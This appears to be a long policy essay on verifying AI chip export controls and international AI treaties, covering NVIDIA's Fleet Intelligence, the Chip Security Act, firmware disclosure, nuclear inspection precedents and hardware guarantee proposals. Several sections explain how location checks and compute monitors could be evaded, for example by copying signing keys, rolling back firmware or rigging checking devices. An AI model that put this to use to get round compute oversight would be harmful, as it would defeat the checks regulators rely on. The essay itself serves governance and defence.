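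In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of AI chips. BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, and by early December Congress was close to passing a law on tracking exported chips.

### Fleet Intelligence as an audit tool

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes NVIDIA describing the service as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* also describes a requirement to provide location information. TecnoAndroid reports that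 NVIDIA gave no start date or method for checking locations, and TechRadar adds that it disclosed no penalties for refusing.

It is unclear from the announcement whether auditors will also receive the results of the service's integrity checks or the firmware versions on its dashboard. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the inventory report page now has columns for firmware versions, and customers can request a signed copy of a report. The notes list no option to omit these columns, so an operator that hands over the standard report may disclose its firmware versions even if BIS asked only for locations.

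NVIDIA's signature shows that the report came from its service and that nobody has changed it since. The data may still have been wrong when the service received it. The release notes list several such faults, all since corrected. The inventory showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, and if the software couldn't detect one GPU in a machine, it failed to send the first record for the whole machine. An auditor comparing serial numbers with shipping records could have mistaken either fault for missing chips. The dashboard also sometimes showed the wrong version of NVIDIA's monitoring program after an upgrade.

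Users can also delete machines from the inventory, so an auditor needs a separate list of what the operator bought. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that before the November announcement, NVIDIA required cloud companies in the region to enrol if they wanted official partner status. Other customers could decline, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from all those who enrolled.

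### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a page that follows the bill. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported from unnamed sources that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package. The sources described the changes to the bill as minimal. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

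Under the June text, Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be a programme of on-site audits, regular declarations by a trusted company that it still controls all its chips, or a location check that uses software or firmware on the chip. Commerce could not require changes to the hardware for this purpose, and the Act would not apply to chips in the United States.

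The text would let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and end user and demand the information needed to maintain that record, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". It does not mention firmware versions, but if firmware carries out the location check, its version is arguably essential, so Commerce could probably ask for it.

Commerce could also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after giving them reasonable time to verify the result or make repairs. This would work much like a property report, because BIS would be told only about failures.

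The June text also protects confidentiality by applying section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, under which Commerce already withholds export licence applications from the public. Firmware versions collected under the Chip Security Act would probably be exempt from release too. If Commerce later develops stronger mechanisms, it must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

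### How a location check depends on firmware

Firmware helps produce the result of a location check, so its version may matter to a regulator even though the chip's location doesn't depend on it. Location checks otherwise seem to be the clearest case for withholding the version.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses a trusted "landmark" server at a known location. The server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with signed proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip whose reply takes *t* milliseconds must be at most 150 × *t* km away.

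If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because the round trip would take nearly 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The server's message contains a nonce, so the chip can't prepare its reply in advance. Slow firmware can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

However, the server has only located whoever holds the chip's signing key. If a firmware flaw lets a smuggler copy the key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen and pass every check. A smuggler could also load an old build with a known flaw, copy the key and then reinstall the current build. A location result is therefore reliable only if the chip cannot run any build that exposes its key. A regulator that accepts the result relies on this property, even if no one has certified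 it.

The firmware version can also help explain false alarms. An update that adds 10 milliseconds to the signing time makes a chip look up to 1,500 km farther away. If 3,000 chips in Malaysia fail the location check on the same morning, a regulator with exact firmware version reports could see whether they had all just installed the same update.

Exact records help less once someone has copied an ordinary signing key, because the thief can claim to be running any build. DICE, a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, addresses this by having a chip derive its keys from a hardware secret and a measurement of its firmware. A key copied from flawed build Y could not then sign valid statements about build X, and the regulator could look for past location replies signed under Y. Without such a design, old records would show only which chips had reported running build Y, and a smuggler might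 have loaded it between two reports.

Fleet Intelligence probably offers weaker evidence than a timed reply signed by the chip. Tom's Hardware describes earlier NVIDIA tracking software that estimated a chip's location from telemetry and network delays. The data collection program runs on the operator's own computers and is not supported by attestation on Hopper chips.

### Chip identity and dummy servers

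Location data is useful to an export-control agency only if it is tied to a particular chip. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware, the alleged scheme involved falsifying paperwork, using dummy server shells, and shipping the real hardware onward after inspections.

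An inspector with a list of chip identifiers could have asked each server to sign a random number and compared the signed replies with the list. An empty shell could not have signed one. The inspector would not have needed the firmware version, because the agency would investigate a missing chip in the same way whatever build it had been running. Inspectors would have to repeat the check, since an operator could ship genuine servers to China the day after passing it. The check also works only if nobody has copied a chip's key.

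### Remote users

A chip can be used to train a model for a company in Beijing without leaving Malaysia. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), but the interim rule that took effect on 19 November changed this.

The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of its arithmetic.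 The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that this equals about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips, which works out to roughly 16,000 TPP per chip.

The limit applies across linked data centres. A provider that rents 500 of these chips to a Chinese company at one site and 300 at a linked site would supply 12.8 million TPP and need a licence.

The firmware contains no information about who owns the customer, so BIS relies on the provider's records. Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres about their customers. If a data centre won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips already in use can also come under the rule if their customers change. Providers that were already over the limit have 90 days to obtain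 a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives them until mid-February 2027.

For this question, an exact report is no more useful than a property report, because neither identifies the customer. Signed chip identities can confirm how many chips a provider has, which helps check its arithmetic. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Fleet Intelligence also records how busy each GPU is. These records might contradict a provider's claim that 1,000 of its chips were idle.

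A court challenge could weaken the November rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. If BIS demanded firmware versions under the rule, the demand would face the same legal doubt and would not help BIS identify the customers.

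### Performance limits

American export rules also limit chips by performance. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications for China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's hardware keeps it under the first limit, at about 16,000 TPP, so the regulator doesn't need to know its firmware version.

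The firmware version would determine a chip's legal treatment if a chipmaker used firmware to bring a faster chip under the limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip's hardware can reach 30,000 TPP but build W caps it at 20,000. The chip would qualify for case-by-case review with build W, but not with a build that lacked the cap.

In 2021 NVIDIA used a similar limit on a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, to roughly halve the speed at which it could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limit relied on checks in the driver, the firmware and the chip. NVIDIA then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on some machines. If a report confirmed only that the maker had signed the software, a card running that driver would have passed.

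"Performance cap active" is a better property, but it should include the cap's value. BIS couldn't tell from "cap active" which chips still complied if it lowered the legal limit from 21,000 to 18,000. The regulator also needs to know that the owner can't switch to an uncapped build between reports.

A regulator has fewer ways to check a chip's cap than its location. It can send an inspector to see whether a chip is in Malaysia, but few people outside the chipmaker could tell whether a cap has a hidden bypass. BIS could time a test calculation, and a chip that finished too quickly would have no working cap. But a slow result wouldn't prove that the cap works, because the operator could have slowed the chip for the test.

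The chipmaker also has a commercial reason to be lenient, because faster chips sell for more. If firmware determines whether an export is legal, BIS should therefore normally receive the exact build. Otherwise, an independent certifier should vouch for the cap, with back-checks and exact records available on demand.

### Security fixes and domestic regulators

An export-control agency needs to know about flaws that would let someone copy a chip's signing key, falsify its identity or remove a performance cap. It has little reason to ask whether the chip has every security fix, so it could ask about a single property, "no known flaw in export-control functions".

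The argument for hiding patch levels from attackers is much weaker than usual for these flaws, because the most likely attacker is the chip's owner or a smuggler who has bought it, and either can already find out which firmware it runs. Hiding the version would keep it only from BIS, the agency trying to catch them.

A domestic regulator responsible for data centre security needs to know about more fixes. Totals for each operator may be enough to set deadlines, and the regulator can usually retrieve exact builds on demand after an incident.

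Other domestic rules don't involve firmware. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. A regulator can check these figures against each other. If each chip draws a kilowatt, 10,000 chips use 10 megawatts, so a site that has imported 10,000 but uses only 2 megawatts must have many that are idle or missing.

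### Whether BIS could use exact reports

A regulator also needs staff who can interpret raw measurements. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would add work for 10 full-time employees at BIS, costing an average of $240,000 each per year, or $12 million in total over 2026–2031. They would finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress, but the estimate includes no firmware analysis.

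Suppose BIS received an exact report every day from each of the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, and 0.1% of the reports contained an unexplained measurement. If each of these took an engineer two hours to investigate, the 100 cases a day would need 25 engineers, two and a half times the extra staff estimated for the whole Act. (The 0.1% and the two hours are invented figures.) An agency that can't investigate an unexplained measurement will respond the same way whatever the measurement is, so for that agency a property report passes the same-action test.

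BIS might also have better uses for the money. Transformer cites an estimate that a location system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on existing Google servers suggests the system could cost less. If smuggling is the main concern, BIS would probably learn more from landmark servers than from a team of firmware analysts.

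But even with property reports, somebody else has to explain the 100 daily mismatches. Under NVIDIA's present system that would often be NVIDIA, even when its own firmware was at fault. BIS could instead run its own verification software, which would automatically compare measurements with reference values, so people would examine only the mismatches. The Act would also require Commerce to consult the Defense and Energy departments, whose technical staff it could ask for help.

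Records that nobody reads at first can become useful later. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that after Bloomberg found NVIDIA Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte presumably kept that record for ordinary business reasons, but it gave investigators a starting point.

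Firmware records could be useful in the same way. If there is a 5% chance each year of an investigation in which they would save 500 units, they are worth 25 units a year even if nobody reads them otherwise. BIS can hire an engineer after an incident, but it can't obtain a record that nobody made. BIS doesn't have to hold the records itself, just as it didn't hold Gigabyte's. A shortage of engineers is a good reason for BIS not to collect exact reports every day, but operators should still keep exact records.

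### The least information each question needs

| Question | Least information needed | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | A timed, signed reply, and a certified property that the chip's firmware protects its signing key | The certifier is right, and the chip can't load an older build that exposes the key |
| Which chip is it? | A signed identifier and a fresh nonce, compared with shipping records | Each chip has its own key, and nobody has copied it |
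| Who uses it remotely? | Records of customers and their owners, with the number of chips each one rents; nothing about firmware | The provider's records are complete and honest |
| Is a performance limit active? | The exact build, or the value of the cap with independent certification | Without the exact build, the regulator can back-check the certifier and retrieve the build later |
| Is it patched? | The number of chips that lack each relevant fix, by operator | An inspector can check the count, and the regulator doesn't need to give orders about individual chips |
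| What happened in an incident? | The exact builds that the affected chips ran, retrieved on demand | The operator kept complete records, can prove that nobody altered them, and produces them in time |

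## Treaties between rival states

A national regulator can choose, pay, check and replace its own firmware certifier, but two rival states would have to share one. If the United States and China agreed to limit how they train AI models, neither would trust a laboratory under the other's control to certify firmware. The inspecting state would fear that the other was cheating, and the state that owns the chips, usually called the host, would fear that inspections were a cover for espionage or sabotage.

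### The H20 dispute

A dispute in 2025 showed that a chipmaker's assurances may not satisfy a foreign government. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors or that anyone could control them remotely, but within weeks news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

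China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its motives may have been partly commercial. But even a regulator with no such motive would have struggled to test NVIDIA's denial. NVIDIA itself would have certified a property report guaranteeing "no backdoors", so the report would only have repeated the denial in signed form. A report of the exact firmware version would have helped a Chinese laboratory find the right firmware to examine, but a backdoor in the chip's circuits would not appear in the firmware.

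The side with more reason to worry depends on who made the chip. If a Chinese data centre uses American chips, China worries about backdoors, and an American inspector can partly trust the manufacturer. If the chips come from a Chinese company such as Huawei, the American inspector has to consider that the manufacturer may have built them to sign false measurements. The ring-signature proof described earlier removes the need for a shared certifier, but it relies on the chip's own signature, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest manufacturer.

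### Three tests for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. The United States and Russia both had surplus weapons plutonium whose exact characteristics were secret. From 1996 to 2002, the two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a project to let the agency verify this plutonium without learning the secrets. A limited check like this can be worth more than a full one that comes too late. The alternative was to wait until the plutonium was in a form that inspectors could examine freely, and Shea (2001) warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that this could take decades.

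The parties agreed to test each sealed container for three attributes, which Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list as follows:

1. It contains plutonium.
2. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.
3. The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

The ratio indicates whether the plutonium is suitable for weapons. Weapon-grade plutonium is at least 93% plutonium-239, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar summary from the Vienna research centre VCDNP. If a sample contained only the two isotopes, a ratio of 0.1 would mean about 91% plutonium-239. The parties had not settled the mass threshold by 2001, but a later Russian prototype used 2 kg.

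The measuring instrument, the AVNG, combined a neutron counter with a gamma-ray detector. Its software calculated the ratio and the mass, compared them with the thresholds, and turned on a green or red light for each attribute. An "information barrier" of shielding, electronics and procedures let the inspector see only the lights. The table shows the correct lights for three test sources that Russia made for the prototype.

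| Test source | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

An item with 5 kg of plutonium and a ratio of 0.05 would produce the same three green lights as the first source. This passes the same-action test if the inspector would treat both items as weapon plutonium and seal them in the same store.

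The parties had to agree on the thresholds beforehand and keep them fixed. Otherwise, an inspector with a perfect instrument could change the mass threshold before each measurement to halve the remaining range, narrowing down a mass between 0 and 4 kg to within about a gram in twelve measurements. A treaty inspector who could redefine a firmware property every week could identify a build in much the same way.

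### Leaks and hidden switches

The host had to be sure that the instrument leaked nothing, and the inspector had to be sure that it wasn't rigged. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, calls the host's check "certification" and the inspector's check "authentication". ("Certification" here has nothing to do with approving firmware builds.)

To prevent leaks, the designers of the AVNG specified shielded cabinets, one-way data lines and no hard drives. Secret readings stayed in memory that lost its contents without power, and a "security watchdog" cut the power if anyone opened the enclosure. Tolk points out that the length of a measurement can also reveal information, because a short one suggests a stronger radioactive source. Firmware checks could leak information in the same way if one build always takes longer than another to sign its reply.

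The inspector's main worry was a hidden switch, a feature that makes the instrument work properly during tests and give false results in use. Tolk warns that performance testing will not detect one. Volkswagen's emissions software worked the same way.

The AVNG therefore had two modes. In the open mode, inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. In the secure mode, they saw only the lights. A control computer tracked the mode but could not send information to the measurement computer, which was supposed to perform the same operations in both modes. That made a hidden switch harder to build but didn't rule one out. Langner and colleagues note that the unclassified test material might be quite unlike the real inventory, so a rigged program could perhaps recognise test sources from their radiation and give correct results only for them.

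An inspector could take an instrument apart to look for a switch, but not after it had measured a secret item, because it might still hold secret data. Tolk's answer is to choose instruments at random beforehand. Suppose the host supplies ten instruments, one of them rigged, and the inspector randomly picks one to use and five to dismantle. The host then has a 10% chance of getting the rigged instrument into use and a 50% chance that the inspector dismantles it. If the host rigs all ten, the inspector is certain to dismantle a rigged one. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the inspector recognises a rigged instrument.)

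### The 2009 demonstration in Sarov

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002. The American and Russian governments declared it a success and left each state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place, according to VCDNP. Work on the AVNG continued under a contract between American and Russian nuclear laboratories. Russian scientists built it in Sarov, a closed nuclear city, and demonstrated it there in June 2009, as Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe in *AVNG System Demonstration*.

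The American observers followed the work by telephone from a conference room in an unrestricted area, away from the instrument, and watched a video of it each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. The object served as a nonce. They also telephoned requests such as "smile and wave at the camera", and at one point chose which plutonium source the Russians would measure next.

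The instrument showed the correct lights every time, even for an "imitator" that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It also shut down when someone opened a door during a secure measurement. But the demonstration used only unclassified sources. For the secure test, the Russians filled in a groove on one container so that the instrument would treat its contents as classified. The demonstration therefore showed that the instrument worked, but not that Russia would let it measure a real weapon component or that a suspicious inspector would believe the result. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues concede in *AVNG Authentication Features* that authentication will generally not produce absolute confidence.

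Specialists disagree about how close the project came to success. The speakers at the VCDNP seminar, both former IAEA officials, thought it had shown that the technical difficulties could be overcome, though one of them, Thomas Shea, described authentication as unresolved. Kütt and Glaser (2019) are more pessimistic. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, they argue that after thirty years of research, no system has satisfied both the host and the inspector, because neither side can fully trust the electronics.

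Kütt and Glaser's prototype for weapons inspections used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped all of them. The processor's designers couldn't have planned a backdoor for an inspection that nobody had thought of yet. An NVIDIA H100 has about 80 billion transistors, 19 million times as many, so nobody could check one as thoroughly.

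Another approach keeps the secret out of the electronics. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes comparing a weapon component with a genuine one by passing neutrons through it. The neutrons also pass through a filter containing an unknown amount of plutonium, so the inspector can infer only the combined total. The random number in the ring-signature proof similarly hides a build's hash.

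Information barriers also make faults harder to explain. Two American prototypes had intermittent problems in secure mode, and the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because they couldn't see diagnostic data. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes only to the host. In an AI treaty, the host might then know that a chip had failed because of a repaired memory channel, while the inspector saw only "fail" and suspected cheating.

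### New START's declared numbers

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which took effect in 2011, avoided most of these problems by regulating missiles, submarines and bombers instead of nuclear material. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* calls such delivery systems a reliable proxy for a country's ability to strike. Each side declared how many it had and where they were, and gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier. Inspectors visited bases at short notice to check these declarations. They could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

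Inspectors could therefore identify each missile while learning almost nothing about the design of its warheads. An AI treaty that limited only the number of chips could similarly rely on signed chip identifiers, declared sites and inspections, without routine firmware reports. As in export control, the identifiers would be reliable only if nobody could copy a chip's signing key.

Counting has drawbacks too. New START did not limit surplus warheads in storage, and a count of AI chips would not show what anyone was doing with them. Inspections also depended on cooperation, which ended when relations were bad. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

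Evidence lockers have the same weakness. A domestic regulator can order an operator to open its locker after an incident, but a state accused of breaking a treaty can refuse. A sealed copy kept in a neutral country might help, provided the host had sent it before the dispute began and the treaty said who could open it.

### Built-in checks and separate devices

A chip's firmware helps produce the attestation about itself, so an inspector who suspects the firmware must also suspect the attestation. This problem doesn't arise with plutonium, which plays no part in operating the instrument that measures it. Proposals for verifying AI agreements address the problem either by making the chip itself trustworthy or by moving the check to a separate device.

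Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider both. They propose six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months:

1. security features built into the chips;
2. network taps, which record data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure things like power use;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. ordinary intelligence work.

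Several imperfect layers can work well together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the built-in features have a 50% chance of missing a violation, the power sensors 40% and the whistleblowers 70%. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 14%. But if a government can deceive the sensors and intimidate the staff as part of one plan, the failures aren't independent and that chance is higher.

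The built-in layer would disclose the most about firmware. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved software. The chipmaker normally gives that approval today, but Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could take over this role by revoking the chipmaker's cryptographic keys. The inspector would then know every build it had approved, and would probably want to examine each one's code first.

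The inspector would also need reference values that don't come from the chipmaker. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create them together by simulating a correct start-up on hardware that keeps the host's code private. Both sides would first have to trust that hardware, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Altered firmware might report a false measurement of itself, so the inspector might have to cut open a random sample of chips and examine the stored firmware under a microscope.

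Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough to verify a treaty, and suggest that fixing them could mean replacing millions. Separate devices, such as power meters, avoid much of this difficulty. A power meter works regardless of which firmware a GPU runs, so the host can keep the version secret. But both sides would need to know exactly what was inside the meter, so Baker and colleagues want simple, identical, open-source designs that both sides have examined. Such devices give less precise results, because a chip's work has to be inferred from outside, and inspectors might need one for every chip.

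*Verification for International AI Governance*, an IAPS report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covers five families of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It describes the ideal as demonstrating compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. It adds that a scheme may be reasonable for data such as road traffic totals but impractical for state secrets. Firmware versions probably fall between the two, and are more sensitive if the chips serve a military customer.

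A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 also assumes little trust between the parties. It would limit the computation used in AI training and verify compliance by tracking chips and monitoring their use. Tracking the chips requires identifiers and counts, as under New START. The firmware has to be trustworthy only if the chips monitor their own use.

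Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the feasibility of 20 such mechanisms and finds that those most necessary for a treaty are the least mature. One example is a meter on the chip that counts its calculations. Current chips have counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, so software can reach them through firmware interfaces. An inspector relying on those counters would have good reason to ask for the exact firmware build. Ansari cites an estimate that a purpose-built meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which means mid-2032 at the earliest if work began now.

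Ansari also argues that inspectors should, like the IAEA, aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering rather than hardware that nobody can alter. This more modest standard would suit a treaty in which states can respond to a discovery, but inspectors would have to visit the devices often enough to see the signs.

### Open-source verification firmware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking each AI chip with a device whose exact firmware would be disclosed to everyone. In this design, called flexHEG, a small "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip and inspect everything going in and out. It could then sign a claim such as "this model was trained with less than *X* operations" without disclosing the exact number. The design would be "fully open source and auditable", and both sides would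 monitor the supply chain.

The two states might check the processor's firmware as follows:

1. Both read the source code and agree on a version.
2. Each compiles it on its own computers, and they confirm that they get the same hash.
3. Each processor reports the hash of its firmware, and the inspector compares it with the agreed one.
4. Both states dismantle some randomly chosen devices to confirm that the hardware matches the published design.

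The third step is an exact report that includes a hash both states have calculated independently. The states need the second step because if someone has altered the compiler, the program that turns source code into firmware, even clean source code can produce a compromised build. Tolk recommends buying compilers anonymously for this reason.

Nuclear researchers had already tried this kind of openness. The UK Government (2010) described an information barrier that Britain and Norway were developing together, the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The project later published its software and circuit diagrams. Its first prototype tested for cobalt-60 as a stand-in, so neither side had to reveal anything about a weapon.

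Even if the guarantee processor is open source, the chipmaker could in principle keep the firmware of the AI chip behind it secret. The table compares what each arrangement would disclose.

| Arrangement | What the inspector learns about the AI chip's firmware | What both sides know about the checking device |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in features (Baker and colleagues) | The approved builds, and probably their code | The AI chip is the checking device |
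| Network taps and sensors (Baker and colleagues) | Little or nothing | The full design and software |
| Guarantee processor (Petrie and colleagues) | Little, beyond signed claims about what the chip did | The full design and firmware |

Attackers could also read the open-source code, and would know which build every device was running. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each processor could be required to install an update at regular intervals, such as every three months, or block its chip. If the deadlines were spread evenly over 90 days and every operator waited for its own, a third of the devices would have a new security fix after 30 days, and the average device would wait 45 days. The interval is adjustable, so the parties could shorten it for a dangerous flaw.

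Petrie and colleagues would allow a group of states to control the rules that the processors enforce. If updates needed both rivals' approval, either could block a security fix. And if a processor stopped its chip for lack of a recent update, one state might be able to shut down the other's data centres by withholding approval for three months. The treaty would need a way to release urgent fixes and keep chips running during a dispute.

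According to Ansari, a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than many small security circuits, but the whole scheme fails if someone breaks the processor. No one has published figures for how much the scheme would slow the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions might have to compromise on security.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are not yet discussing verification at this level, at least in public. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

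In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that a US-China dialogue on AI had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The article mentions no inspections, chip reports or other ways for either country to check the other's claims.

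Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive AI governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

Even an incident channel might sometimes carry exact firmware versions. If a flaw in one build caused an accident in an American data centre, the United States could name the build and leave China to find any chips running it, much as aviation regulators did with the A320. Neither side would have to say which of its own chips ran the build. But a government might delay the warning until its own operators had fixed the flaw.

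### When properties alone could be enough

Rival states could accept a property report from a certifier they ran together. Laboratories from both states would examine each build, and the verifier would pass it only if both had signed its hash. Each state would then know every approved build but not which chips ran which build. This would protect operators' configurations and hide which chips were unpatched, but it would do little to help a chipmaker keep its code from a rival state.

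A joint certifier that required approval from both states would wrongly reject more builds, as domestic certifiers would under the same rule. Either state could also reject builds to delay the other's industry. A laboratory that found a flaw in the rival state's firmware might approve the build and report the flaw to its own country's intelligence service. Publishing the code would make the flaw harder to keep secret, because outside researchers could find it too.

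Rivals could also keep the AI chip's firmware secret if they jointly inspected the equipment that monitors the chip. The inspector would know the exact build and design of the network tap or guarantee processor, but would learn only a property of the chip's work, such as "below the training limit". The equipment has to observe that property without relying on the chip's firmware. A power meter can indicate that a data centre is busier than its owner declared, but it can't detect a hidden function in a GPU's firmware that nobody has activated.

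The remaining case is an agreement under which missing one violation does little harm. Suppose that a forbidden training run takes 12 weeks, and that each weekly check has an independent 20% chance of detecting it. The chance of detecting it before it ends is

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%.

If the inspector misses the run in the first week, it has eleven more chances to catch it, and the other state still has time to respond. But repetition doesn't help if the host has rigged the device, because the same trick will probably work every week.

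Some violations take only minutes. If a treaty banned copying a dangerous model out of a monitored data centre, for example, the inspector might have only one chance to detect the copying, with a 20% probability of success, and could not undo it. An inspector relying on the chips' firmware to prevent this would need to examine the exact build beforehand and confirm that every chip was running it.
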